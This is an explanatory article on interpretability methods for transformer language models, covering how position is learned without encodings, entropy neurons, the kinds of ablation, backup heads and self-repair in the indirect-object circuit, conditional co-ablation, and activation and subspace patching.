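Language models without GPT-2's position vectors can work nearly as well as ordinary ones, even though the architecture seems to leave them no way to tell one word order from another. Attention computes an average, and an average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained such models in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*. At 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better) was 13.10 without position vectors and 13.05 with learned ones.

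The information probably comes from the causal mask, the rule that a position can't attend to later positions. Suppose a head attends equally to every token the mask allows, and only the first token carries a certain mark. The head's output contains the mark at full strength at the first position, half strength at the second and 1/i at the i-th, so later components can use its strength to determine how far into the text a position is. In a one-layer model, the output at the last position still couldn't depend on the order of the tokens before it. From the second layer on it can, because the representations of those tokens can already contain information about their own positions.

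Haviv and colleagues only conjectured that models count preceding tokens, but several results support a role for the causal mask. A probe could recover positions from the activations within four layers. The model also used word order, since its average loss on a randomly chosen token rose from about 4 to about 11 when the researchers shuffled the preceding text. They also trained a model that fills in missing words and has no causal mask. Its perplexity was 147 without position vectors and about 4 with them. The exclusion therefore holds for this type of transformer but not for the type that generates text.

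*Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that probes can read token positions from a causal transformer with random weights, so the information is present before any training. It is less clear how trained models extract this information. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) proposes that they rely on the similarity between the vectors of nearby tokens.

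### Neurons can matter without writing to the output

A component in the last layer has no later layers to influence. If its output also has almost no effect on any token's logit, it seems safe to rule it out. Some neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small fit this description. They write almost entirely into the dozen or so of the residual stream's 768 dimensions that barely affect the logits.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined neurons that didn't change the logits directly but had unusually large weights. Because training penalises large weights, the researchers suspected that these neurons were useful. If so, the neurons had to work by some other route. This was itself an argument by elimination, and the researchers then tested its conclusion.

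The proposed route was the final normalisation. A large vector in the ignored dimensions increases its divisor, which shrinks every logit. The ranking of the tokens hardly changes, but the model becomes less confident. For example, if a neuron raised the divisor by a quarter, GPT-2 small's average logit difference between "Mary" and "John" would fall from 3.56 to 2.85, which halves the odds to about 17 to 1. Researchers call neurons that work this way entropy neurons, because entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are.

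To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed, then repeated this with the divisor frozen. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, sometimes most of it. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

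Baroni and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with a constant in place of the divisor, which barely reduced the models' accuracy. In the original GPT-2 Medium, replacing the activation of any of the top three entropy neurons with its average changed the loss. Doing the same in the version with a constant divisor had no effect. Fine-tuning alone weakened the neurons somewhat but didn't disable them.

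In the same work, Baroni and colleagues measured the error from holding the divisor fixed when splitting logits into contributions from each component. For attention heads in GPT-2 small, the estimates were off by 49% of the average size of the true direct effects. A small estimated contribution is therefore weak grounds for excluding a component, even when the only question is its direct effect.

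### What training makes components do

A proof that small one-layer models can't do induction covers every such model that training could produce. Huben and Morris's heads are only a construction. They remove one reason for excluding attention from a calculation, but training may never produce them. *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that training produces the mechanism it constructs, but only for matching a single token in a simplified model with most of the parts set in advance. For three tokens, it reports only an experiment in which the trained model's attention patterns resembled those of the construction.

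We therefore need experiments to find out what trained components do, though knowledge of the architecture can help to interpret them. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how models assemble words that are split across tokens. They took words that are normally a single token in Llama 2 7B and split them in two. If the model combines "fo" and "lder", the residual stream at "lder" should resemble the one it produces for "folder" as a single token. By the second-to-last layer, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.94. For "food", split into "fo" and "od", it was only 0.51, so the model had largely failed to reconstruct the word.

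The researchers paired successes with failures and copied one component's output from the successful run into the failed one, a method called activation patching. In 6,254 pairs that shared their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output in layer 1 (counting from zero) closed 1% of the gap between failure and success, while copying the MLP output in the same layer closed 53%.

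Copying the attention output between runs with the same first piece couldn't change much, because attention carried nearly the same information in both and its outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.95. This test therefore can't rule out a role for attention in assembling words. In 6,409 pairs that shared their second piece instead, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or", copying the attention output closed 53% of the gap.

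Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention brings in information about the first piece and the MLP combines it with the second. They found the same division in all twelve models they tested, though in some it was spread over five to ten layers. The architecture supports the claim about attention, because only attention moves information between positions. When both runs have "or" at the second position, any difference between them at that position must have arrived through attention.

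The claim about the MLP is less secure. In the "folder" and "food" pairs, the MLP's output also reflects which second piece the model is reading, so copying it could help even if the MLP hadn't combined anything. When the researchers set the MLP's output to zero in successful runs, the average similarity fell from 0.95 to 0.78. That is a real drop, but 0.78 is still far above the 0.51 for "food", so other layers must account for much of the similarity.

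## Does removing a component show whether it can be ruled out?

Busigin and Pinter ablated an MLP layer by setting its output to zero. Ablation means removing a component to see whether the behaviour persists, and it is the most common way to rule a component out. But a component that performs the function can seem uninvolved when others compensate for its loss, as the backup name movers do. Ablation can also make a component seem necessary when it carries no information about the task, because later layers rely on its constant output.

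### What to put in the component's place

A researcher can't simply delete a head, because later layers need some vector where its output used to be. Let a(x) be the component's output on input x, and let M(x, v) be the model's prediction on x when the researcher replaces that output with v. There are four common choices of v:

| Type of ablation | Altered model | What it tells a researcher |
|---|---|---|
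| Zero | M(x, 0) | What would happen if the component added nothing |
| Mean | M(x, ā), where ā is the average of a over many inputs | What would happen if the component gave its typical output every time |
| Resample | M(x, a(x′)), where x′ is another input drawn at random | What would happen if the component responded to the wrong input |
| Optimal | M(x, a\*), where a\* is the constant that changes the model's predictions least on average | How well the model could do if the component's output couldn't depend on the input |

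A component's output can be written as a(x) = ā + d(x), its average plus its departure from that average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which examines attention heads in reasoning models, notes that zero ablation removes both terms and mean ablation removes only d(x). If the average is close to zero, the two methods should give similar results. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tested this on units that language models use for grammar. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose average activations are tiny, accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, whose averages are often well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

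Wang and colleagues found that replacing a head's output with zeros gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, and suggested that later layers might rely on the head's average output as a fixed part of their input. They used mean ablation instead, which replaces the output with its average, so they had to choose which sentences to average over. An average over ordinary "Mary and John" sentences would still contain information those sentences share, including that one name occurs twice. They therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, and kept the same template to preserve grammatical information.

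Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can harm a model's performance. The replacement deletes information about the current input, and the effect of this deletion is what the researcher wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, suppose John is the repeated name in the current sentence, and an S-inhibition head's output is replaced with its output from a sentence that repeats Mary. The model loses the signal to ignore John and gains a signal to ignore Mary.

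Optimal ablation keeps spoofing as low as possible. Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average, because the damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest value. For the median head or MLP layer on indirect object identification, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as replacement with zeros. By Li and Janson's reasoning, most of the damage from the other three methods came from spoofing.

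Replacing components with zeros can also make a circuit look better than it is. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) replaced the components that its method had identified as necessary for a prediction with zeros, means or resampled values, and the results agreed to within seven percentage points. When it instead kept those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros but in only 3% with resampled values. The prediction survived more often with zeros because they also removed the components that normally lower the right answer's score.

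None of these choices stops later components from reacting to the change. Optimal ablation corrects for damage that makes a component look more important than it is, but not for compensation, which makes it look less important.

### Why three name movers looked dispensable

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers while checking whether they had missed any heads. They removed all three name movers at once and expected the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

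Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment with zeros and a single sentence template, for which the intact model's logit difference was 2.57. They compared the loss from removing each group of heads together with the sum of the losses from removing its members one at a time:

| Heads removed | Separate losses added up | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
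| The three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| The eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing one name mover lowers the logit difference by about 0.10 on average, or 4%. A researcher who tested heads one at a time and ignored effects below 5% could easily have ruled out the heads that do most of the copying. Removing all three together lowers it by 11%, which is noticeable but still makes them look like a minor part of the mechanism. The drop reaches 1.30, or 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects, only when the backups are removed too.

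Even then, about half of the logit difference remains, and the model still gives the right name the higher logit in 71% of sentences. So a claim that only these eleven heads favour Mary would also be false.

Gong and colleagues also measured each group's direct contribution to the logit difference. In the intact model, the name movers contributed 2.52, the backups 0.57 and the other 133 heads −0.77. After the researchers removed the name movers, the backups contributed 1.68 and the other heads 0.39. The backups' contribution rose by 1.11 and the other heads' by 1.16, so the heads named "backups" account for just under half of the total increase. The other heads include the two negative name movers, which normally lower Mary's score.

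Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 small had learned to compensate for removed components because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too much on any of them. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, and called it the Hydra effect. Their models had been trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda published the most systematic study of self-repair up to that point. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that they traced part of the effect to the final normalisation and part to a few neurons in late layers, and concluded that self-repair was noisy and probably had no single mechanism.

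Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, show how much each mechanism contributes. If D is the total direct contribution of the heads that a researcher removes and H is the amount by which the logit difference actually falls, then

D − H = R + B + N

where R is the amount by which suppressing heads reduce their opposition to the right answer, B is the change in the contribution of all the other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of normalisation. When they removed the ten strongest name-retrieving heads from GPT-2 XL, the model recovered 0.97 logits. Reduced suppression supplied 0.32 of this and the other components 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

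They also compared six sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they removed enough heads to take away 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered about 0.55 logits, so its logit difference ended up slightly higher than before. Someone who looked only at the output would have concluded that the heads did nothing useful. In the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the logit difference still fell by about 0.38.

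This suggests that removal is less misleading in larger models, at least for this task, though larger models still have backups. In a second experiment on the 12-billion-parameter model, removing heads with a direct contribution of 0.85 lowered the logit difference by 0.58. When Gupta and colleagues also stopped the responding heads from changing their output, the drop grew to 0.88. Yet the direct contributions of all the remaining heads, excluding the suppressing ones, had risen by a net total of only 0.07. That total was a poor measure of how much the response mattered because it subtracts any falls from the rises and leaves out effects that pass through later components.

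### How can a researcher find the backups?

Testing every pair or trio of heads would take too long, but a researcher who suspects that head C performs a function can remove C and test the others again. This is the idea behind conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose. They start with a set S of components that they believe perform a function. For each other component u, they measure how much the model's predictions change when they remove u alone, and how much they change when they remove u after S has gone. If z stands for the intact model's logits and a subscript for the components removed, the score is

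score(u) = E(z_S − z_{S,u}) − E(z − z_u)

E measures the size of a change in the logits. If the change for token i is vᵢ, and the intact model gave that token probability pᵢ, then E(v) is the average over sentences of

Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ pᵢ vᵢ

This is the variance of the logit changes, with likely tokens counting for more. An equal rise in every logit gives zero, as it should, since it doesn't change the probabilities.

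Because of the subtraction, a head that matters equally with and without the name movers scores zero, however much it matters, while a backup that does little until the name movers are removed scores high.

Gong and colleagues prove that certain measurements on the intact model can't always replace this procedure. Their proof uses a small invented model with a main route, a backup b and an irrelevant component n. Let q be 1 if the main route is working and 0 if it isn't, and let b and n each be 1 unless someone removes them. The logits are

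z = z₀ + [q + (1 − q)·b]·w

where w is the direction that favours the right answer. While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. Removing b changes nothing, and so does removing n, which doesn't appear in the formula at all. The slope of the output with respect to each is also zero. When q is 0, the bracket equals b, so removing b destroys the answer and removing n still does nothing. Any score calculated from a component's activation, its slope and the effect of removing it alone must therefore treat b and n as the same.

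To test the method on GPT-2 small, they took the three name movers as S, ranked the other 141 heads, and checked how high the eight known backups placed. They report this as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing would give 0.5, and conditional co-ablation gave 0.941. Removing heads one at a time from the intact model gave 0.603, and the best standard intact-model score, which uses gradients, gave 0.665. Removing S without the subtraction gave 0.758. The choice of replacement made little difference. With means, resampled values or random noise instead of zeros, conditional co-ablation scored between 0.961 and 0.974, while removing heads one at a time never exceeded 0.753.

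Gong and colleagues tested whether any large disturbance would activate the same heads. They searched 5,000 random trios of heads for the 16 that most closely matched the name movers in depth, in the damage from removing them and in the size of the change to the predictions. Using these trios as S gave an average AUC of about 0.40, which is worse than guessing. The method therefore seems to find backups for the particular heads removed.

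The main result is somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the eight backups by removing the name movers. To address this, Gong and colleagues made a second list of backups using only the intact model. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and would copy it, but contribute little directly. They found five, three of them already known as backups. Conditional co-ablation identified the five with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for removing heads one at a time.

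The second list also shows how limited the proof is. The proof shows that activation, slope and single removal can't distinguish a backup head from an irrelevant one, but it doesn't rule out distinguishing them by what they do. For copying names, ranking heads by how much they attend to Mary from the last word gave an AUC of 0.96 without any ablation, slightly better than an elaborate set of removals. However, this approach requires the researcher to know what role to look for.

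A high AUC doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked heads are all backups, either. Only four of the eight known backups were among the method's top eight heads, though the other four heads might be backups that nobody had recorded. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the method's top eight heads at their original outputs, so that they couldn't compensate, the logit difference fell by a further 0.90. The further drop was 0.57 when the eight known backups were held instead, and 0.27 for a random set of eight, with wide variation. But it was 1.97 for eight heads chosen only because they were active at the same time as the name movers, so a large drop doesn't prove that a head is a backup.

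The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Gong and colleagues compared their score with directly measured compensation in twelve other tests, one for each combination of four groups of heads and three prompt forms. The rank correlation was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.12.

Testing 141 heads takes little compute: 283 runs per sentence in addition to the intact run. The main limitation for an argument by elimination is that the researcher must already know S. The procedure finds rivals hidden by C, but if rivals A and B hide each other, removing C won't expose either.

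### Were the backups already at work?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that "backup" components respond to the main component all the time, even in the intact model, and that ablation just changes the signal they respond to. On their account, the word "backup" is misleading because it suggests a spare part that switches on only when the main part fails.

Their main experiments use a different task, in which a model classifies a statement as true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact asserted. In each of four models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that account for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the correct answer.

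Instead of removing the core, they set it to a series of values. Suppose a core neuron's activation is a(x) on a statement and a(x′) on its partner. Let m be the midpoint of the two and Δ = a(x′) − a(x). They set the activation to

m − λΔ/2

where λ is the "dose". At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = 0 it doesn't distinguish true from false, and at λ = −1 it has its partner's value. At each dose they measured how much another part of the model, r, helped the right verdict. To do so they replaced r's activation with the one it would have on the partner statement, in a model whose core they had altered in the corresponding way, and recorded how far the logit difference fell. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, they propose that this contribution follows a straight line:

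E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r·λ

A component r is called a counterweight if its slope γ_r is negative and a relay if it is positive. One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma 2 9B has an intercept of −0.33 on true statements and a slope of −0.73. In the intact model (λ = 1) it contributes −1.06, which pulls towards the wrong verdict. It contributes −0.33 at λ = 0 and +0.40 at λ = −1. The same line gives all three contributions, though someone who compared only the intact model with the altered one might think that the neuron had started compensating for the alteration.

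Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions that receive the core's signal. The slopes of 68 of them, 52 counterweights and 16 relays, differed reliably from zero. After fitting the lines at three doses, they tested two more, λ = ½ and λ = −½, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the new results, depending on the model. They could also partly predict the size of a slope from the weights alone, using how closely the core's output direction matches the direction that r reads from the residual stream, with a rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models.

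On this view, the standard types of ablation each apply a dose, λ, that the experimenter doesn't choose. Replacing the core's activation with v is the same as setting λ to 2(m − v)/Δ, which varies from sentence to sentence. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation of heads 9.6 and 9.9 gives a typical dose of about zero. But for head 9.6, the dose falls outside the range from −1 to 1 in 40% of sentence pairs. Outside that range, the response levels off and the law no longer holds.

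The evidence for an exactly straight line is not strong. Ahmad and colleagues report that a curve through the original three points and straight segments joining neighbouring points both predicted the results at the new doses better than a single straight line did. Their results show a smooth response that a line fits fairly well. They fitted averages over several hundred statement pairs, which could look smooth even if a component switched on abruptly at a different dose for each statement. They deliberately picked 81 directions whose weights favour or oppose words related to truth, so the proportions may not hold for other components. All the main results come from one task with a one-word answer.

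They repeated the experiment on indirect object identification, using heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers fitted the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, the negative name mover that McDougall and colleagues had studied, had a slope of −0.89, seven times the next largest. Head 10.0 also had a negative slope, even though it is a name mover, which suggests that name movers partly back each other up.

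Backup head 10.6 seems to count against the dose account. Its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when Gong and colleagues set all three name movers to zero, but Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope for it. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Ahmad and colleagues altered only two of the name movers and measured effects in a different way.

Gong and colleagues' own measurements support the dose account. They turned the name movers down in four equal steps and measured the average additional loss from removing a backup. This loss rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The backups were also contributing 0.57 before anything was removed. Gupta and colleagues' results fit too, since much of the recovery in small models comes from suppressing heads that were already lowering the correct name's score.

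A negative slope means only that a head contributes less when the core's signal is stronger, so it doesn't show that the head opposes the right answer in the intact model. Head 10.7 does lower Mary's score, but the eight backups together raise it, and they raise it more when the name movers are weaker.

Under either account, a small effect on removal is poor grounds for ruling out a name mover. But how a researcher should look for backups depends on which account is right. If backups switch on suddenly, the researcher has to remove the main component completely to find them. If they respond in proportion, weakening the main component slightly should be enough, and this disturbs the rest of the model less.

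### When removal does damage for the wrong reason

A large effect can also mislead. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons, mostly by how much setting them to zero reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong letters.

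These neurons passed the usual checks. Zeroing all 12 cut the logit difference by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The effects of zeroing each neuron separately added up to almost exactly the combined effect. On ten new questions, zeroing neurons chosen using the original questions still cut the logit difference by 24%. These results would normally suggest that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

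Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with the ones they had on other capital questions. The logit difference changed by 1% or less, even when the right answer to the other question was the opposite letter. If the neurons carried information about Paris, values from a question about another city should have lowered the logit difference by more than that. The replacement had little effect because the neurons' activations hardly vary between questions. They were typically about 2.5 in magnitude and differed from the average over other questions by only 0.12, so nearly all of a(x) was ā in the notation used earlier.

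So the model needs these neurons to have roughly their usual values, but there is no sign that they help it choose between Paris and Stockholm. They may do something that every question of this kind requires, such as helping the model answer with a letter. Replacing their values with those from similar questions couldn't reveal such a role, because the replacements would do the same job. Selecting neurons by how much damage zeroing them does also made this outcome more likely, because it favours neurons with large constant activations.

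In an argument by elimination, a researcher might mistakenly keep neurons like these on the list as rivals to the component that recalls the capital, or rule out everything else and wrongly conclude that they recall it. Comparing them with random neurons doesn't prevent these mistakes, because random neurons don't have large constant outputs that the model relies on. Yavuz recommends also using values from other inputs as a check.

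Researchers still have reasons to use zero ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* compared heads that appeared when a model learned to reason with heads from the original model. Under mean ablation, removing either group lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, so the test didn't distinguish them. The paper used zero ablation instead and treated a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads in some way. That interpretation is reasonable, but it is much weaker than the claim that the heads do the reasoning.

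In a second study, Yavuz tested how many of the neurons in a group are necessary. A demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, prompted the study. Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answered "Simba" after Goodfire removed 18 neurons. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

Yavuz tried something similar on three smaller models, using questions that take two steps. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to identify Simba and then Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and copied in the activations they had when the model was asked only for the main character. This is activation patching rather than removal. The patching made the model rank the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", above the final one in 28 of 32 cases. Patching 12 random neurons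 never had this effect.

A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested all of them. In 26 of the 28 cases, six neurons or fewer could change the answer, and in eight cases a single neuron could. In 17 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. So even within the chosen 12, more than one set of neurons could often change the answer, and nobody tested sets outside the 12.

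The answer also changes more easily when the model was less confident originally. When the original logit difference was below 4, separate subsets could each change the answer in 13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 13 when it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation. But it is plausible, because a small change almost anywhere in the model could switch the answer when the competing answers have similar logits.

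The neurons in this study seem to be tied to particular questions. When Yavuz tested the same neurons on a different two-step question, copying in activations from that question's own first step had little effect. But copying in activations from an unrelated two-step question did considerable damage, typically about half as much as the activations that brought in "Simba". Part of the effect therefore came from disrupting the right answer, whatever the new activations contained.

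## What does activation patching show that removal does not?

Ablation starts with a model that gives the right answer. Activation patching can also start with a model that gives the wrong answer and test whether one component's activation is enough to correct that answer. It also lets the researcher choose which information to change, whereas ablation removes everything a component contributes.

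The method compares two prompts. The clean prompt might be "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris", and the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in", which should lead to "Rome". To test a component, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store (or "cache") the component's activation.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the logits of "Paris" and "Rome".
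3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the component's activation with the stored one and let the later layers respond as usual.
4. Calculate how far the answer has moved back towards "Paris".

If LD is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the normalised effect is

(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose LD is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. Patching raises LD by 6 of the 8 points between the corrupted and clean runs, so the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. An effect of 0 means the copy changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean answer completely. The two prompts need the same number of tokens, as *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) points out, because otherwise their positions don't line up.

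In activation patching, the choice of prompts determines what the experiment tests. To complete "The Colosseum is in", a model has to recognize that the sentence is in English, is about the Colosseum and asks for a location. Ablating a component does damage if the component matters for any of these, so the damage doesn't show which one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain how patching can separate them. Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and copying them from an Italian translation changes only the language.

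Copying a component's activation from one prompt to another has little effect if the component does much the same thing on both, as with the neurons in Yavuz's capital-city questions. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find components that distinguish the two politicians, but not one that makes the model answer with the name of a country. So if patching a component has no effect, that is a reason to think it doesn't handle the difference between the prompts, but not that it plays no part in the task.

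### Sufficient or necessary?

Restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to bring back the right answer. Researchers can also put a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the normal activation is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first method denoising and the second noising. Noising is a form of resample ablation in which the researcher picks the other input, but no type of ablation is equivalent to denoising.

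The two tests can disagree, as in a hypothetical network with two routes, A and B, that each have the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The correct output is 1. The OR version of the network outputs 1 if either route is 1, and the AND version outputs 1 only if both are.

| Network | Activation copied | Output after restoring it in the corrupted run | Output after disrupting it in the clean run |
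|---|---|---|---|
| OR | A | 1 | 1 |
| OR | B | 1 | 1 |
| OR | A and B | 1 | 0 |
| AND | A | 0 | 0 |
| AND | B | 0 | 0 |
| AND | A and B | 1 | 0 |

In the OR network, disrupting only A or only B has no effect because the other route still supplies the answer. A researcher who used only this test would wrongly exclude both routes and attribute the function to some third component. Restoring each route separately reveals both. In the AND network, restoring one route doesn't help while the other is still corrupted, so the restoring test wrongly excludes both routes, while the disrupting test reveals them.

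Either test alone can also make one route look solely responsible for the answer. Restoring A in the OR network brings back the whole answer, although B can do the same. Disrupting A in the AND network destroys the whole answer, although A is useless without B. To tell the two networks apart, the researcher has to both restore and disrupt one route on its own, because patching A and B together gives the same results in both networks.

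Real components are rarely this clear-cut. Heimersheim and Nanda compare backup heads to an OR gate, but note that backups usually make up for only part of a loss. In the original work on the Hydra effect, they made up for about 70%. Disrupting the main head should therefore usually still have a visible effect, though the smallest Pythia model that Gupta and colleagues tested made up for the entire loss.

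Many components simply add to the logit difference, and their sum can look like an OR gate or an AND gate if the researcher checks only whether the answer is right. Suppose components A and B each add 2 on the clean prompt and nothing on the corrupted one. If the rest of the model contributes −1, either component alone makes the total positive, as in an OR gate. If the rest contributes −3, both are required for a positive total, as in an AND gate, even though A and B contribute the same amounts as before. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend a continuous measure such as the logit difference when searching for components.

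A restored activation also carries the results of the earlier computation that produced it. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's invented examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron is enough to recover the answer, because its stored activation already includes the head's effect. Restoring only the head is not enough, because the neuron also needs the word "Peace". Someone who relied on this test would exclude the head, although the model can't do the task without it.

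The same problem occurs in GPT-2 small. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, changed the second "John" to "Mary" and then restored the activations of the S-inhibition heads. The normalised effect was 1.04, slightly more than full recovery. Restoring these heads is therefore sufficient to bring back the right name, even though they seem only to steer the name movers.

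A failure to restore the answer is also hard to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, warns that a clean activation may be incompatible with the corrupted context around it. The component might still perform the function when the rest of the model runs normally.

### The corruption and the metric

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the results depend on choices that researchers often treat as details. One is whether to corrupt the prompt by swapping a word for a similar one or by adding random noise to the vectors that represent it. Another is which word to corrupt. In each experiment they restored one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average.

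When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" and measured the logit difference, both methods detected only one of the three name movers. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every combination of method and metric detected all three. A researcher who had tried only the first version could have excluded two of the heads that do most of the copying. Zhang and Nanda attribute the difference to the two versions tracing different information. Changing the second "John" changes which name is repeated, whereas changing the first "John" and "Mary" while keeping their positions fixed shows where the model processes the names themselves.

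Noise causes a further problem because it produces inputs unlike those the model was trained on. The name movers' attention to Mary averaged 0.58 on clean sentences. On noisy ones it was 0.26, with 0.21 on John, so the noise had disrupted how these heads select a name as well as removing information. Restoring the S-inhibition heads on these noisy inputs recovered only 0.49 of the logit difference. Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful, although it normally helps by signalling the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words instead of adding noise wherever possible.

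The metric matters most for components that lower the right answer's score. After the swap, the average probability of "Mary" was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching a head had to lower it by about 0.027 for the head to count as detected. Patching negative name mover 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, so the head went undetected, although its effect on the logit difference was clear. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005, and neither negative name mover was detectable using probability.

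The logit difference can also mislead. In the corrupted run, the model strongly favours the wrong name, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower that name's logit and look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

### Can a direction matter if its layer doesn't?

Researchers can also patch a single direction and leave the rest of a component's activation alone. If a is the current activation, a′ the stored one and v a vector of length one, the patched activation is

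a + (a′·v − a·v) v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along a direction can make that direction seem to carry information that the model carries elsewhere. Its simplest example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first hidden value has no connection to the output, and the second is connected but always zero, so only the third carries x to the output.

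The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ is v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. Patching it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, as it would if the direction carried x. But the patch has moved part of the difference between the two runs from h₁, where it had no effect on the output, into h₂, where it does.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They used optimisation to search the layer 8 MLP for a direction that signals whether the repeated name came first or second. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this layer. Patching the direction cut the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the layer's whole activation raised it by 8%. A large part of the direction lay in dimensions that the layer's output matrix maps to zero, and removing that part shrank the reduction to 13.5%.

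Makelov and colleagues also searched the residual stream just after layer 8. Patching the best direction there reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, so the model now usually preferred John. The effect was still 127.5% after they removed the part of the direction that the name movers can't read. They therefore regard this direction as real and the one in the MLP as an illusion.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test can reject a correct explanation. In the three-value network, the direction of h₃ is the correct one. But removing the part that doesn't affect the output turns (0, 0, 1) into (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

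The formula for patching requires a vector of length one, but this result depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. With rescaling, the right direction gives 5 and passes, but the misleading direction also gives 5. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is better than the right direction's output. So Wu and colleagues are correct that the test doesn't identify the right direction in this network, with or without rescaling.

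They also argue that the direction in GPT-2 is too weak to count as a discovery, since patching it changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Circuits usually have several components that contribute to the same signal, so a component would be important if patching it removed nearly half of the logit difference, even if patching it alone rarely changed the answer.

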